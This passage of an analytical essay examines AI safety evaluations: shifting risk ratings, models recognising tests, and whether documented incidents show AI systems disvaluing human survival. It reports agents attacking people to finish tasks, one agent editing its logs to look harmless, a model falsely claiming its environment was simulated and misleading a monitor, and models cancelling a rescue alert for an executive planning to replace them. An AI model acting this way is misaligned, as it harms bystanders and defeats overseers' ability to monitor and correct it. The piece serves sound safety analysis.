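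Developers' assessments of risk have not consistently risen or fallen with each new model. Anthropic rated the risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 but "low" for the later Opus 5.5. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions give reason to doubt that each new model will be safer than the last. But a more capable model can deserve a worse risk rating even if it is no more prone to harmful conduct, because its failures could do more damage.

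### When models recognise a test

Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the rate at which a model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. These mentions therefore don't explain Astra's better result, although a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

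A model could also behave worse when it recognises a test, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

Suppose a model attacks in 10% of the runs it believes are real and 40% of those it believes are simulated. If it believes a tenth of the runs are simulated, its measured attack rate is 13%. If a newer version with the same attack rates believes half are simulated, the measured rate rises to 25%, though it is no more dangerous in situations it believes are real. This could explain some of the increase from Sol to Astra in AISI's test. Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and AISI couldn't tell how much this affected Astra's behavior.

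Mythos 5 is a reason not to be reassured by this, because it also wrote that it was in a simulation when it was not. Its statements led one of the monitoring systems that Anthropic later tried on the transcript to wrongly conclude that no real harm was being done. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to other copies of Mythos 5 without the rest of the episode, they were much more likely to recognise it as coming from a real system. A model that believes a target is fake because that is convenient could therefore do real damage without deciding to hurt anyone.

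### Whether any system disvalued human survival

None of these incidents shows an AI system that treated human survival as bad in itself. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that the models had goals beyond the exercises they were given. AISI likewise attributed the July attacks to persistence at a task. The agent in the worst case did try to deceive people by editing its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it, but apparently it did so to get its code accepted.

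The incidents also don't show a system that treated humanity's survival as an obstacle to its goals. The agents treated particular people as obstacles or as means, and a maintainer whose approval they wanted was useful to them alive. The nearest case is another scenario in *Agentic Misalignment*, in which an executive who planned to replace the AI was trapped in a room with too little oxygen. Many models cancelled the emergency alert that would have saved him, acting as if one person's death would serve their goals. But Lynch and colleagues had designed the scenario to be extreme, nobody was in danger, and the models may have known that. After training on insecure code, some models called for humans to be eradicated, but they only wrote about it.

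The incidents are better evidence of recklessness, which is closer to the indifference that Omohundro and Soares describe than to hatred. Like the chess robot, Mythos 5 had an assigned task and did things to strangers that helped it finish. But complete indifference doesn't fit all the evidence. Opus 4.7 held back more often when it had reason to think its attack was unauthorised, and even Mythos 5 stopped when it could no longer treat its victims as imaginary. An agent that cared only about finishing would have had no reason to stop unless it expected continuing to count against it.
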